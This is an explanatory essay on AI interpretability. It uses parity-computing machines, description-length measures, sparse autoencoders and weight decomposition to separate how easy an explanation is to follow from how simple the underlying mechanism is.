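# Does an easily understood explanation of an AI model mean a simple mechanism?

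## Three things that can be simple: the behaviour, the mechanism and the explanation

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what trained AI models do and how. An explanation may be a diagram, a short program, a highlighted passage of the input or a sentence of English. People praise explanations for being simple, and many researchers also hope that a model's inner workings will turn out simpler than its size suggests. These two kinds of simplicity are easy to confuse, but an easily understood explanation doesn't show that the mechanism is simple, nor does a simple mechanism make the explanation likely to be right.

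### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation made of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in a dense network every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples, so nobody decides what any particular neuron will do. Most language models are transformers, which also have attention heads, units that carry information from one position in a text to another.

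A *component* is any part that an analysis treats as one unit, such as a single weight, a neuron or an attention head. The *mechanism* behind a behaviour is the set of components that produce it, together with their interactions.

Single neurons are often poor units of analysis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Many analyses therefore work with *features*. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activity (the numbers its neurons produce on a given input) that researchers treat as representing one property of the input, such as the presence of a colour word. To find features, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.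 These features come without labels, so a person or another model has to name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour. They test this by *ablation*, which means replacing a component's activity with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and checking how the output changes. If the network still shows the behaviour after they ablate everything outside the circuit, the circuit is enough to produce it.

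### One behaviour, three machines

A string of eight bits can have an odd or even number of ones. For example, 10110000 has three, which is odd. At least three quite different machines can classify all 256 possible strings correctly.

The first is a chain of seven XOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first gate combines bits one and two, the next combines that result with bit three, and so on to the end of the string. Each gate outputs 1 if the bits combined so far contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

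The second is a lookup table with 256 rows, each giving the answer for one string. It doesn't count or combine anything.

The third is a dense network. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) contains a proof that a single layer of N ReLU neurons between input and output can compute the parity of N bits, so eight such "hidden" neurons suffice here. The proof begins by setting every weight in the first layer to 1, so that all the hidden neurons receive the same total. If the bits are 0s and 1s, that total is simply the number of ones, *k*. Let the neurons switch on once *k* passes 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, and combine them like this:

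max(0, *k*) − 2·max(0, *k*−1) + 2·max(0, *k*−2) − … − 2·max(0, *k*−7)

The result alternates between 0 and 1 as *k* increases. For three ones it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for four it is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0.

That solution is built by hand, and training won't necessarily find it. *Optimal Convergence Rate in Feed Forward Neural Networks using HJB Equation* (2015) trained networks with 30 hidden neurons and 300 weights on eight-bit parity, using 20 random starting points for each training method. Plain backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting weights, never succeeded, while two other methods succeeded every time. But we can't tell from a success rate whether a successful network counts the ones, memorises strings, or does something nobody has a short name for.

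One sentence describes the behaviour of all three machines exactly: the output is 1 when the number of ones is odd, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has read it can predict all 256 answers, but can't tell from it which machine produced them. The machines do differ in how they fail when a part breaks. Erasing one row of the table makes the machine fail on that one string. Fixing the output of the third gate in the chain at 0 makes the answer wrong whenever the first four bits hold an odd number of ones, which is the case for 128 strings. If the neuron that switches on when *k* passes 1 is ablated in the hand-built network, the output is at least 1 for any string that contains a one, so the network in effect classifies all of those strings as odd.

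"Simple" can describe the *behaviour*, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs, the *mechanism*, which produces that mapping, or the *explanation*, which is what a person reads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a related distinction using David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what physical form it takes. The parity sentence belongs to the first level. "Carry a running bit", "look up the row" and "count, then zigzag" are rival claims about the algorithm. The weights and wires belong to the physical level. Researchers already know nearly everything about a neural network at that level but still don't understand the system.

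### Faithful to the output, faithful to the steps

An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it correctly predicts the model's outputs, and *mechanistically faithful* if its steps match the steps inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the second property explanatory faithfulness. Under their definition, which researchers can in principle check, the explanation's intermediate values should closely match the model's activity at each layer, over some stated range of inputs. The explanation "It carries a running odd-or-even bit along the string" perfectly predicts the outputs of both the chain and the table, but it passes this test only for the chain.

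Many evaluations have failed to separate behaviour from mechanism. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) surveyed how researchers tested faithfulness in language processing and identified the assumptions behind these tests. One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The three parity machines are a counterexample, since they make the same predictions by different processes. Jacovi and Goldberg report that the assumption is in use but leave the debate over its merits to later work. Outputs can still be used to reject an explanation, because an explanation that implies the wrong outputs must be wrong somewhere, but one that implies the right outputs may still describe the wrong steps.

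A third property, *plausibility*, is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that "explains" a model's answers by highlighting random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users take the better-looking highlights as a sign that the answer is good, and they make better decisions as a result, but the highlights don't show how the model reached its answer. If a judge takes an explanation as a model's actual reasoning for predicting that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst kind.

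They conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This seems right about people's impressions, but a person can still test an explanation by disabling part of the model and observing what happens, since the evidence then comes from the experiment. They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because an explanation of a large model is an approximation that loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it is wrong.

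Researchers estimate faithfulness through proxy tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes its measurement as an open problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. One difficulty is that a mechanism may have more than one correct description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on two-bit parity (XOR). The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and run each one alone. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers and, for each, an average of about 536 ways to read the neurons as logic gates that fit their activity. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow these to a single explanation.

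When Méloux and colleagues repeated the exercise across many small networks, none had just one circuit with just one interpretation. The median number of interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, though training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. They acknowledge that these are toy networks, and language models may behave differently. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that a network has one idealised internal explanation against which to compare all others. The two may be compatible, because a network's activity on a given input is a fact even if there are many ways to interpret that activity as logic gates. But in that case, an explanation can be mechanistically faithful only under a chosen interpretation.

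### What a count depends on

Mechanistic complexity is the number of components, connections or bits needed to specify a mechanism. It depends on the level at which the analyst chooses to describe the mechanism, so it is not a fixed property of the machine. The trained parity network, for example, might be described as one hidden layer, 30 neurons or 300 weights.

The available vocabulary matters just as much. *Simplifier* (2025), which presents a tool for shrinking logic circuits, uses parity to show how much the gate count can change. Eight-bit parity takes 7 gates if any two-input gate is allowed. Removing XOR, which leaves only gates of the AND and OR type with free negation, triples that to 21. Written as a list of conditions that must all hold, each an OR of bits or negated bits, parity needs 128 conditions, one to rule out each string with an even number of 1s. As a table it has 256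 rows. *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* (2015) explains why 21 gates is the minimum without XOR. Fixing one input bit of the smallest possible circuit makes at least three gates unnecessary, and the remaining circuit still has to compute the parity of the other bits, or its opposite. Repeating this seven times removes at least 21 gates.

Ease of understanding, meaning how quickly and correctly a person can use an explanation to reason about the model, depends partly on the reader. "XOR of all eight bits" is a complete account to someone who knows XOR and meaningless to anyone else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that the best explanation depends on the concepts a reader starts with and on what the reader wants to do, since a crude intervention needs less precision than a safety guarantee. They also suggest that networks may use concepts people lack altogether.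 And they warn against treating brevity as understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the document inside it but no clearer.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It calls a model *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The trained parity network is nearly simulatable but not necessarily decomposable, because a person could work through its 300 multiplications by hand and learn nothing about what any neuron is for. Every row of the lookup table has an obvious meaning and finding one answer takes a single glance, but nobody can hold all 256 rows in mind at once. Lipton noted that the total size of a decision tree can also grow much faster than the work needed for one prediction, and he suggested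 that simulatability might need two versions, one for each quantity. He also argued that no family of models is intrinsically interpretable, since a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Both of Lipton's terms remain in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses them to classify models, and limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. This assumes that a tree's size reflects how easily a person can follow it, which needs testing. To test it, researchers need to define simulatability as a property of the explanation rather than the model. From here on, simulatability means the degree to which a person given the explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs.

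### Four combinations

With ease and complexity defined separately, there are four ways to combine them, and the parity machines supply an example of each.

| | Few components | Many components |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy explanation** | The seven-gate chain, described as "carry a running odd-or-even bit along the string" | The 256-row table, described as "a stored answer for every string, 1 where the number of ones is odd" |
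| **Hard explanation** | The hand-built network with eight hidden neurons, described by its weights and thresholds | The trained network with 30 hidden neurons, described by its 300 weights |

Only the columns describe the machine itself, since the rows depend on the explanation and its reader. If someone puzzling over the eight-neuron network learns that it counts the ones and then zigzags, the network moves up a row even though no weight has changed. The trained network might also move up if somebody found a good description of what it does. A machine can also change columns when the unit of counting changes. For example, a parity table and a table filled in by 256 coin flips have the same number of entries, but a one-line rule generates the first, while the second takes 256 bits to write down.

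The top right and bottom left cells show that ease of understanding and simplicity of mechanism don't always go together. Because the machines in the cells are invented, they can't show how often this happens in networks that people train and use. The evidence has to show whether ease of understanding rises as mechanistic complexity falls, when researchers measure the two independently, and whether simpler explanations are more faithful. Simpler explanations might be more faithful because a mechanism with few parts leaves room for an account that is both short and complete. But they might not be, because the easiest way to shorten an explanation is to leave the mechanism out. The parity sentence leaves it out and is still right about all 256 strings.

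## How methods put numbers on complexity, ease and faithfulness

The parity machines were small enough to describe in full, but a language model has far too many parts for that, so researchers use numerical measures to compare mechanisms and explanations. A program can compute most measures of complexity from the network alone. Measuring ease of understanding requires a reader or a substitute for one, and measuring faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the network.

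### Counting parts

The simplest measure of complexity is a count. Researchers count the rules in a rule list and the nonzero weights in a network, because a zero weight passes nothing on. In a sparse autoencoder, they count the nonzero features on each input and average over many inputs to get a number called L0. The size of a circuit is its number of nodes (components) or edges (connections). The seven-gate parity chain has seven nodes, with 14 edges running into them.

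Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this kind of simplicity parsimony. They warn that it is often unclear what should count as one entity, and that a very complex object and a very simple one each count as one. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, an attention head contains about 197,000 weights and a neuron about 1,500, yet a circuit of five heads and a circuit of five neurons both have size five. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony from conciseness, which is the explanation's length in bits, and from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation.

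*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) points out that training can't directly optimise the ratings that people or language models give to features, so researchers train for sparsity and hope that understandable features follow. This has made L0 popular, but it leaves out the size of the dictionary. Picking 30 features out of a thousand takes less information than picking 30 out of a million, yet L0 is 30 in both cases.

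### The two-part code

Description length puts these different costs into one unit. It is the number of bits needed to write something down in a code that sender and receiver have agreed on. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits an explanation of some data and then whatever the receiver needs to correct it:

total bits = bits of the explanation + bits needed to correct it

Suppose the data are the 256 entries of an eight-bit table. Sending them one by one takes 256 bits. Suppose also that the table follows the parity rule except at three entries, and that the rule takes 40 bits to state. The sender transmits the rule, the number of exceptions (about 8 bits) and which three they are. There are 2,763,520 ways to choose three entries out of 256, so identifying them takes about 21 bits, and the total is about 69. For a table filled in by coin flips, listing the exceptions would take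 roughly as many bits as sending the table, and the 40 bits used for the rule would be wasted.

The minimum description length principle selects the explanation that minimizes the sum of two lengths, that of the explanation itself and that of the data described with its help. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat the first length as the explanation's complexity and the second as its lack of faithfulness, but they don't simply add the two. A scientist with noisy data can't tell how much of the misfit is noise, but an analyst has all of a network's weights and so can set a limit on the error, then look for the shortest explanation within it.

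For a sparse autoencoder, the message about one input has to identify the active features and give their strengths. If *k* features out of *N* are active and each strength takes *b* bits, the length is

log₂ C(*N*, *k*) + *k*·*b*

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *N*. With 16,384 features, 50 of them active and 8 bits for each strength, this comes to 486 + 400 = 886 bits. With 1,048,576 features and 30 active, it is 492 + 240 = 732 bits. If both reconstruct the activity equally well, the second code is both sparser and shorter. It also has 64 times as many features for somebody to label.

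Neither total includes the dictionary, which the receiver also needs. Suppose the activity is a list of 768 numbers, as in the smallest GPT-2, and each dictionary entry stores 768 numbers at 8 bits each, or 6,144 bits. If the dictionary is sent once for about a million inputs (2²⁰), the small one adds 96 bits per input and the large one adds 6,144, which brings the totals to 982 and 6,876 bits. With about a billion inputs (2³⁰), the large dictionary adds only 6 bits per input, and its total is the lower one, at 738 bits compared with 886. More data reduces the number of dictionary bits per input, but labeling a million features still takes just as long.

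### One feature for every data point

Sparsity alone can't make a code understandable. If each of those million inputs has its own dictionary entry, exactly one feature is active at a time. L0 is then 1, the lowest it can be without leaving inputs blank, and the message for each input takes 20 + 8 = 28 bits. But the features just repeat the inputs, so labelling them would mean describing the data set one item at a time. In the full two-part code, which includes the dictionary, each input takes 6,172 bits, 28 more than sending its activity with no explanation.

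Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar comparison for GPT-2, using a looser formula, L0·(*b* + log₂ *N*), that counts the bits needed to identify each active feature separately. A public autoencoder with 25,000 features (*N*), 65 of them active (L0), needs about 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) at 7 bits per feature strength (*b*). Sending the raw activity at the same precision takes 5,376 bits per token. They report 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one entry per possible 128-token passage, but that figure comes from multiplying the 1,999 bits that identify the entry by 7. Their formula adds the 7 instead, which gives about 2,006 bits.

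The autoencoder's code is still the shortest after this correction. The memorising dictionary's code is now shorter than the raw activity, but only because the comparison doesn't count the length of the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a dictionary is sent only once, while messages accumulate with the data, but a dictionary that memorises also grows with the data. They also acknowledge that the comparison favours the autoencoder, which captures 93% of the variance in the activity, while the other two codes are exact.

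Ayonrinde and colleagues then tried the principle on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of many widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error, rounded the strengths of the active features to about 5 bits and calculated the description lengths. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned dots and small fragments. Very wide, very sparse ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the data set. The shortest code came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This fits the idea that short codes pick out parts people recognise, but the evidence is how the features look in one simple data set. They did not test whether readers could do more with the strokes than with the fragments.

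Minimising L0 and minimising bits can also lead to opposite choices of features. Suppose properties A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An autoencoder can learn one feature for each, which makes L0 0.2. Or it can learn "A without B", "B without A" and "both", which lowers L0 to 0.19 because no two features are ever active together. Ayonrinde and colleagues prove that L0 always falls when features split in this way. But if an efficient code transmits each feature's presence or absence separately, splitting increases the bits per input from about 0.94 to 0.95. In this example, splitting saves bits only if A and B occur together in more than about 2.5% of inputs, and by chance they would do so in only 1%. If they occurred together in 9% of inputs, splitting would reduce the bits per input from about 0.94 to 0.60.

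The shortest code may not be readable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity. This means that the explanation of several active features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without this condition, a reader would have to learn how features combine, and 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs.

### Splitting the weights

A dictionary of features describes the network's activity, which is the result of its calculations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the minimum description length principle to the network's weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network into parts, each of which is a full set of weights. It trains the parts so that they add up to the original weights, few are necessary on any one input, and each is simple.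 If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, the method should gather those weights into one part that matters only when the network uses that fact.

For each input, the method uses gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights) to estimate how much each part contributes. It keeps the top *k* parts, runs the network with only those and adjusts them until the output matches the original. A separate penalty pushes each part towards low rank, meaning its weight matrices read from and write to only a few directions of activity.

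Braun and colleagues call the first requirement faithfulness and note that it is stricter than behavioural faithfulness. But meeting this requirement guarantees little by itself, because splitting the weights at random also gives parts that add up to the original weights. In some experiments, they also had to train the parts to match the network's internal activity, because the method might otherwise find parts that produced the right output through a different calculation.

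The researchers tested the method on toy networks whose correct decomposition they knew. One had 50 neurons and computed 100 simple functions, one for each input number, so the functions had to share neurons. The method still found a part for each function. When the researchers removed half the parts but kept those relevant to the input, the output usually changed little. When they removed the relevant parts too, the error rose sharply. Some parts also contained a piece of a second function. In another network, which compressed 40 input features into 10 numbers, the parts pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6% too small.

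The method was hard to scale. Every part took up as much memory as the whole network, the analyst had to guess *k* in advance, and gradients often poorly predict what happens when a part is removed. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large parts with rank-one pieces. Each piece sits in a single weight matrix, reads from one direction of activity and writes to one other. A small trained network predicts each piece's causal importance on a given input, a number *g* between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a random number between *g* and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes *g* towards 0. A piece with *g* = 1 therefore stays at full strength, while a piece can have *g* = 0 only if the output stays the same whatever its strength. This version recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks, including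 some that the earlier version had failed on.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted the importance scores to text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more to what follows, but a predictor that uses only a piece's own activity may give both occurrences the same score. The new version therefore uses the whole sequence.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. Of these, 9,972 had non-negligible importance, and on average about 205 mattered at any one position in a text. The first of their two main changes to the approach was to add deliberate attacks to the random ablations. An optimiser searches for the strengths of supposedly unimportant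 pieces that would damage the output most, and training then adjusts the pieces to withstand the attack.

A thought experiment in the same paper shows why unimportant parts should have to be harmless in every combination. For each input, one could invent a set of weights that gives the right output and mark it as the only important part for that input. One last part, never marked important, would make the parts add up to the network. Only one part would be active at a time and the outputs would be perfect, yet nothing in the parts would reflect how the network works. This is the weight equivalent of the dictionary with one feature per data point. The requirement rules it out, because switching on the parts that belong to other inputs would spoil the output.

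The second change was a penalty on frequent use. A rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces did one job when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Each use of a piece adds log₂(1 + the piece's total number of uses) to the penalty. A piece that is fully important at 1,000 positions adds about 9,967, while two pieces that divide those positions equally add about 8,969 together, so training now favours separating the jobs.

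The result withstands only mild attacks. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of "unimportant" pieces can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much resistance is enough. They don't want complete resistance, because an attacker can also exploit faint noise in circuitry that plays almost no role.

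They also faced the old problem of what to count. They compared their pieces with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer's calculation using sparse features. A piece and a transcoder feature differ in size, so they used two counts of active units and one of active parameters. Their method reproduced the model better for a given size on all three counts, but the advantage disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives. They concede that a short list of weights is only a proxy for a short account of the calculation. There is not yet a principled, general measure of how simple a single piece is.

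### Adding a cost for the reader

None of these numbers depends on who reads the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues try to include the reader by splitting description length in two:

compositional description length = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe what each component does and how the components are wired together. It depends on the model and on how the analyst divided it into components. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to connect those components to concepts the reader already has, so it varies from one reader to another. The sum of the two is an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible explanation, because anyone who has the components, their wiring and their translation into human terms can work out the explanation.

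They calculate the representation cost of a small classifier that takes 64 input numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram. As a single block, the classifier has 256 weights and three diagram elements, for a total of 2,048 + 48 = 2,096 bits. Dividing it into a shared stage, an animal stage and a colour stage reduces the weights to 208 but adds wiring, which brings the total to 1,824 bits. The colour stage does not need the shared stage, and cutting the wire between them lowers the total to 1,744 bits.

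Whether a new division is better overall depends on the reader as well. Write R and I for the representation and interpretation costs before the change, and R′ and I′ for the costs after it. The new total is no larger than the old one exactly when

R′ + I′ ≤ R + I

and moving terms across gives

R − R′ ≥ I′ − I

Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. The left side is the saving from compression and the right side is the extra work for the reader. Cutting the wire saves 80 bits, so the criterion is met if the interpretation takes at most 80 more bits. If the new components were unfamiliar and took another 100 bits to explain, the model would be more compressed but the whole account would be 20 bits longer. This could happen if an analyst replaced several components that match familiar concepts with one compact component that matches none. The criterion compares upper limits,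 and lowering an upper limit doesn't prove that the shortest explanation has become shorter.

The criterion is simple algebra and doesn't show whether compression usually helps. To address that question, Gauderis and colleagues turn to explanatory optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. They suggest building this conjecture into the code by giving short descriptions to structures people tend to find readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks models in the same order as the reader's interpretation cost does, compression never raises that cost, and the criterion always holds.

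But this guarantee assumes that compressible parts match human concepts, which is what needs to be shown. Gauderis and colleagues are right that their formal results don't require the conjecture to be true, since the guarantee is conditional. But the practical advice to compress a model in order to understand it does require something like the conjecture. Their classifier doesn't test this assumption. They describe its code as naive and admit that it lacks the ranking property, and they state, without measuring it, that cutting the wire doesn't raise the interpretation cost. That seems plausible for one wire in a small diagram, but much less obvious for 9,972 pieces of a language model.

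### Measuring ease

Gauderis and colleagues keep human judgement out of their calculation, so they don't directly measure the interpretation cost. Experiments with readers come closer to measuring it. In the most direct test of simulatability, researchers give people an explanation and some new inputs, ask them to predict the model's outputs, and count the correct predictions. They need a comparison group without the explanation, because people can sometimes predict well without one. If a spam filter passes 90% of messages, for example, anyone who always answers "not spam" will be right 90% of the time.

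Response time measures effort that accuracy doesn't capture. Someone given the 300 weights of the trained parity network could predict its outputs perfectly, but it might take an afternoon. Response times have to be interpreted alongside accuracy, because people who give up and guess also answer quickly. Some researchers count the operations a reader must perform to use an explanation. Others ask people to rate how clear or satisfying they find it, which is easy to do but mostly measures plausibility.

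Because people are slow and expensive, researchers often use language models instead. To score a feature's label, they usually follow a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. One model receives passages of text with the feature's activity on every token, and writes a label. A second model, the simulator, receives only the label and some passages, and predicts the feature's activity on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

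Suppose a feature's activity on the words "the red bus passed crimson flags" is 0, 8, 0, 0, 6, 0. From the label "the word red", a simulator might predict 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, which scores 0.76. From "colour words", it might predict 0, 8, 0, 0, 8, 0, which scores 0.99. The score is a correlation, which ignores scale, so predictions half the true size would still get a perfect 1. The score also depends on which passages are used, because a label that fits a feature's strongest activity may be wrong about its weak activity. A good label of this kind describes when the feature is active, but not what the rest of the network does with it.

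Intruder detection measures how easy a piece is to understand without needing a written label for it. Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model sets of examples in which all but one activated the same piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Their pieces scored much better when the researchers disregarded importance values below 0.1, and then did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer. Bushnaq and colleagues defend this cut-off because it hardly changes the performance of the model being studied, but the measured ease of a piece still depends on a threshold that the analyst chooses. Finding the intruder also shows only that the other examples have something in common, which a human reader may or may not be able to name.

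### Measuring faithfulness

Output agreement is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model give the same answer. It measures only behavioural faithfulness, which is why the parity sentence agreed perfectly with three different machines. For models that output probabilities, researchers often use KL divergence instead.

Ablation tests look further inside. Researchers usually score them by loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to the token that actually comes next. The share of loss recovered is

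(loss with everything ablated − loss with the explained part kept) / (loss with everything ablated − loss of the full model)

A result near 100% can hide a large gap, as the 67-million-parameter model shows. The full model's loss was 2.71, and it rose to 3.02 when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with an importance above 0.5. Those pieces recover 96% of the loss if the baseline is a model that guesses evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary, which has a loss of about 10.8. But Bushnaq and colleagues also found that the original model had needed only 8% of its training to do equally well. Most of the fall in loss comes early in training, when a model learns things like which words are common, so a high share of recovered loss may be weak evidence that the pieces capture the finer skills learned later.

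Swapping internal values tests whether a model follows the steps an explanation describes. For example, one explanation of the parity chain is that it carries a running odd-or-even bit. On 10110000, the first four bits contain three ones, so the third gate should output 1. On 11110000, they contain four, so it should output 0. A researcher runs the chain on the first string but replaces the third gate's output with its value from the second. The explanation implies that the final answer should change from odd to even, and in the chain it does. Over many pairs of inputs, the score is the share of swaps whose result the explanation predicts correctly. The lookup table has no running bit to swap, so the explanation doesn't apply to it.

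In a trained network, the analyst first has to choose how to map the network's activity to parts of the explanation, such as "the running bit". Gauderis and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that, if this mapping may take any form, an analyst can fit any explanation to any network. A good swap score therefore counts for more when the mapping is simple. Gauderis and colleagues would also check each component separately, asking whether a reader could use its explanation to reconstruct what it does to within a fixed error. An explanation may pass a test on ordinary text but fail once researchers change the network's internal values.

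### What each number leaves out

| Number | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or nonzero weights | How many there are | How complicated each one is and how they interact |
| Active features per input (L0) | How few features describe one input | The size of the dictionary and the work of labelling it |
| Circuit nodes and edges | How much of the network the circuit uses | The contents of each node; an attention head counts the same as a neuron |
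| Two-part description length | Bits for the explanation plus bits to correct it | Whether anyone can read the code |
| Weight pieces per input | How few pieces the output depends on | How the pieces interact, and how simple each calculation is |
| Compositional description length | Representation cost plus a cost for the reader | A way to measure the reader's cost |
| Prediction accuracy | Whether readers can anticipate outputs | Effort, and whether the explained steps are the real ones |
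| Response time | How long readers take | Whether their answers are right |
| Ratings | How convincing or clear an explanation seems | Whether readers can use it, and whether it is true |
| Simulated label score | Whether a language model can predict activity from a label | Human readers, and the feature's effect on the output |
| Intruder detection | Whether a unit's examples have something in common | What they have in common, and what the unit does |
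| Output agreement | Whether explanation and model give the same answers | The steps between input and output |
| Loss recovered under ablation | How much performance the explained part preserves | Whether the description of that part is right, and skills that barely affect the average loss |
| Swapped internal values | Whether internal changes have the predicted effects | Swaps nobody tried, and the freedom to choose the mapping |

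## Arguments and theorems about short explanations of complex models

Measurements can only compare particular explanations of particular models. Some researchers have tried to answer the question for all large models by arguing or proving that no explanation of them can be both short and correct. The informal arguments are about how much an explanation can leave out and still be correct. Most of the theorems are about explanations that leave nothing out, so they have limited implications for the explanations researchers actually write.

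### The case against a short mechanistic account

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott set out the pessimistic argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Its premises are roughly these:

1. A complex system, such as the weather or a brain, owes its behaviour to countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components.
2. Today's AI models are complex systems, and their complexity is what makes them powerful.
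3. People can only work with a short explanation, ideally one that fits in short-term memory.
4. Compressing a model that far keeps its general patterns but loses its edge cases, the inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer.
5. Edge cases are essential to performance, and they are often where the risks arise.

If all five claims are true, a mechanistic explanation that is short enough to use leaves out what a safety researcher most needs to know. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, more than a billion times the size of a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably be made orders of magnitude more efficient. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an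 image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

The first premise doesn't rule out short explanations by itself. A bicycle tyre holds roughly 10²³ molecules, but a one-line law gives its pressure from the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas. The law doesn't predict where any one molecule will go, but inflating a tyre doesn't require that. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept explanations of this kind. They recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to detect or change traits such as honesty. So their objection is to short explanations in terms of neurons and circuits. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a component, since a pattern of activity across many neurons can itself be a component of a mechanism.

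The point about efficiency applies only to an explanation of everything a model does. For example, a paragraph on how a language model closes brackets would not let anyone rebuild the rest of the model. The size of the weight file is also only an upper limit on how much there is to explain, because some weights may be redundant or have no effect.

The premise about edge cases is harder to dismiss. The AI Frontiers essay cites a 2023 project in which Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, does one task. They found a group of components that seemed to carry out the task, but these performed worse when its format changed slightly. This example shows why agreement on typical inputs isn't enough, though one case can't show that every short account will fail this way.

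### Explanations longer than a paragraph

The opposite view is explanatory optimism, the conjecture that Gauderis and colleagues suggest building into their code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state it in terms of concepts. A model may use concepts that people already have, concepts that people could learn with effort or a good explanation, and "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into human terms. If a model's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, interpretability research can make little progress.

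The strong version of the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both cover only systems within some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for later work to define. The idea resembles computational universality, which means that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps a mind that can explain some things can, with enough time, explain anything that a comparable mind knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that this is true. They argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak version, but that need isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

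The optimists and pessimists disagree less than they seem to. Under strong optimism, the reader can have plenty of time, memory aids and other tools, so a thousand-page explanation that a team studies for years would count as understandable. Hendrycks and Hiscott want an explanation that a person can hold in mind. Both sides could be right about a model whose understandable explanation is very long.

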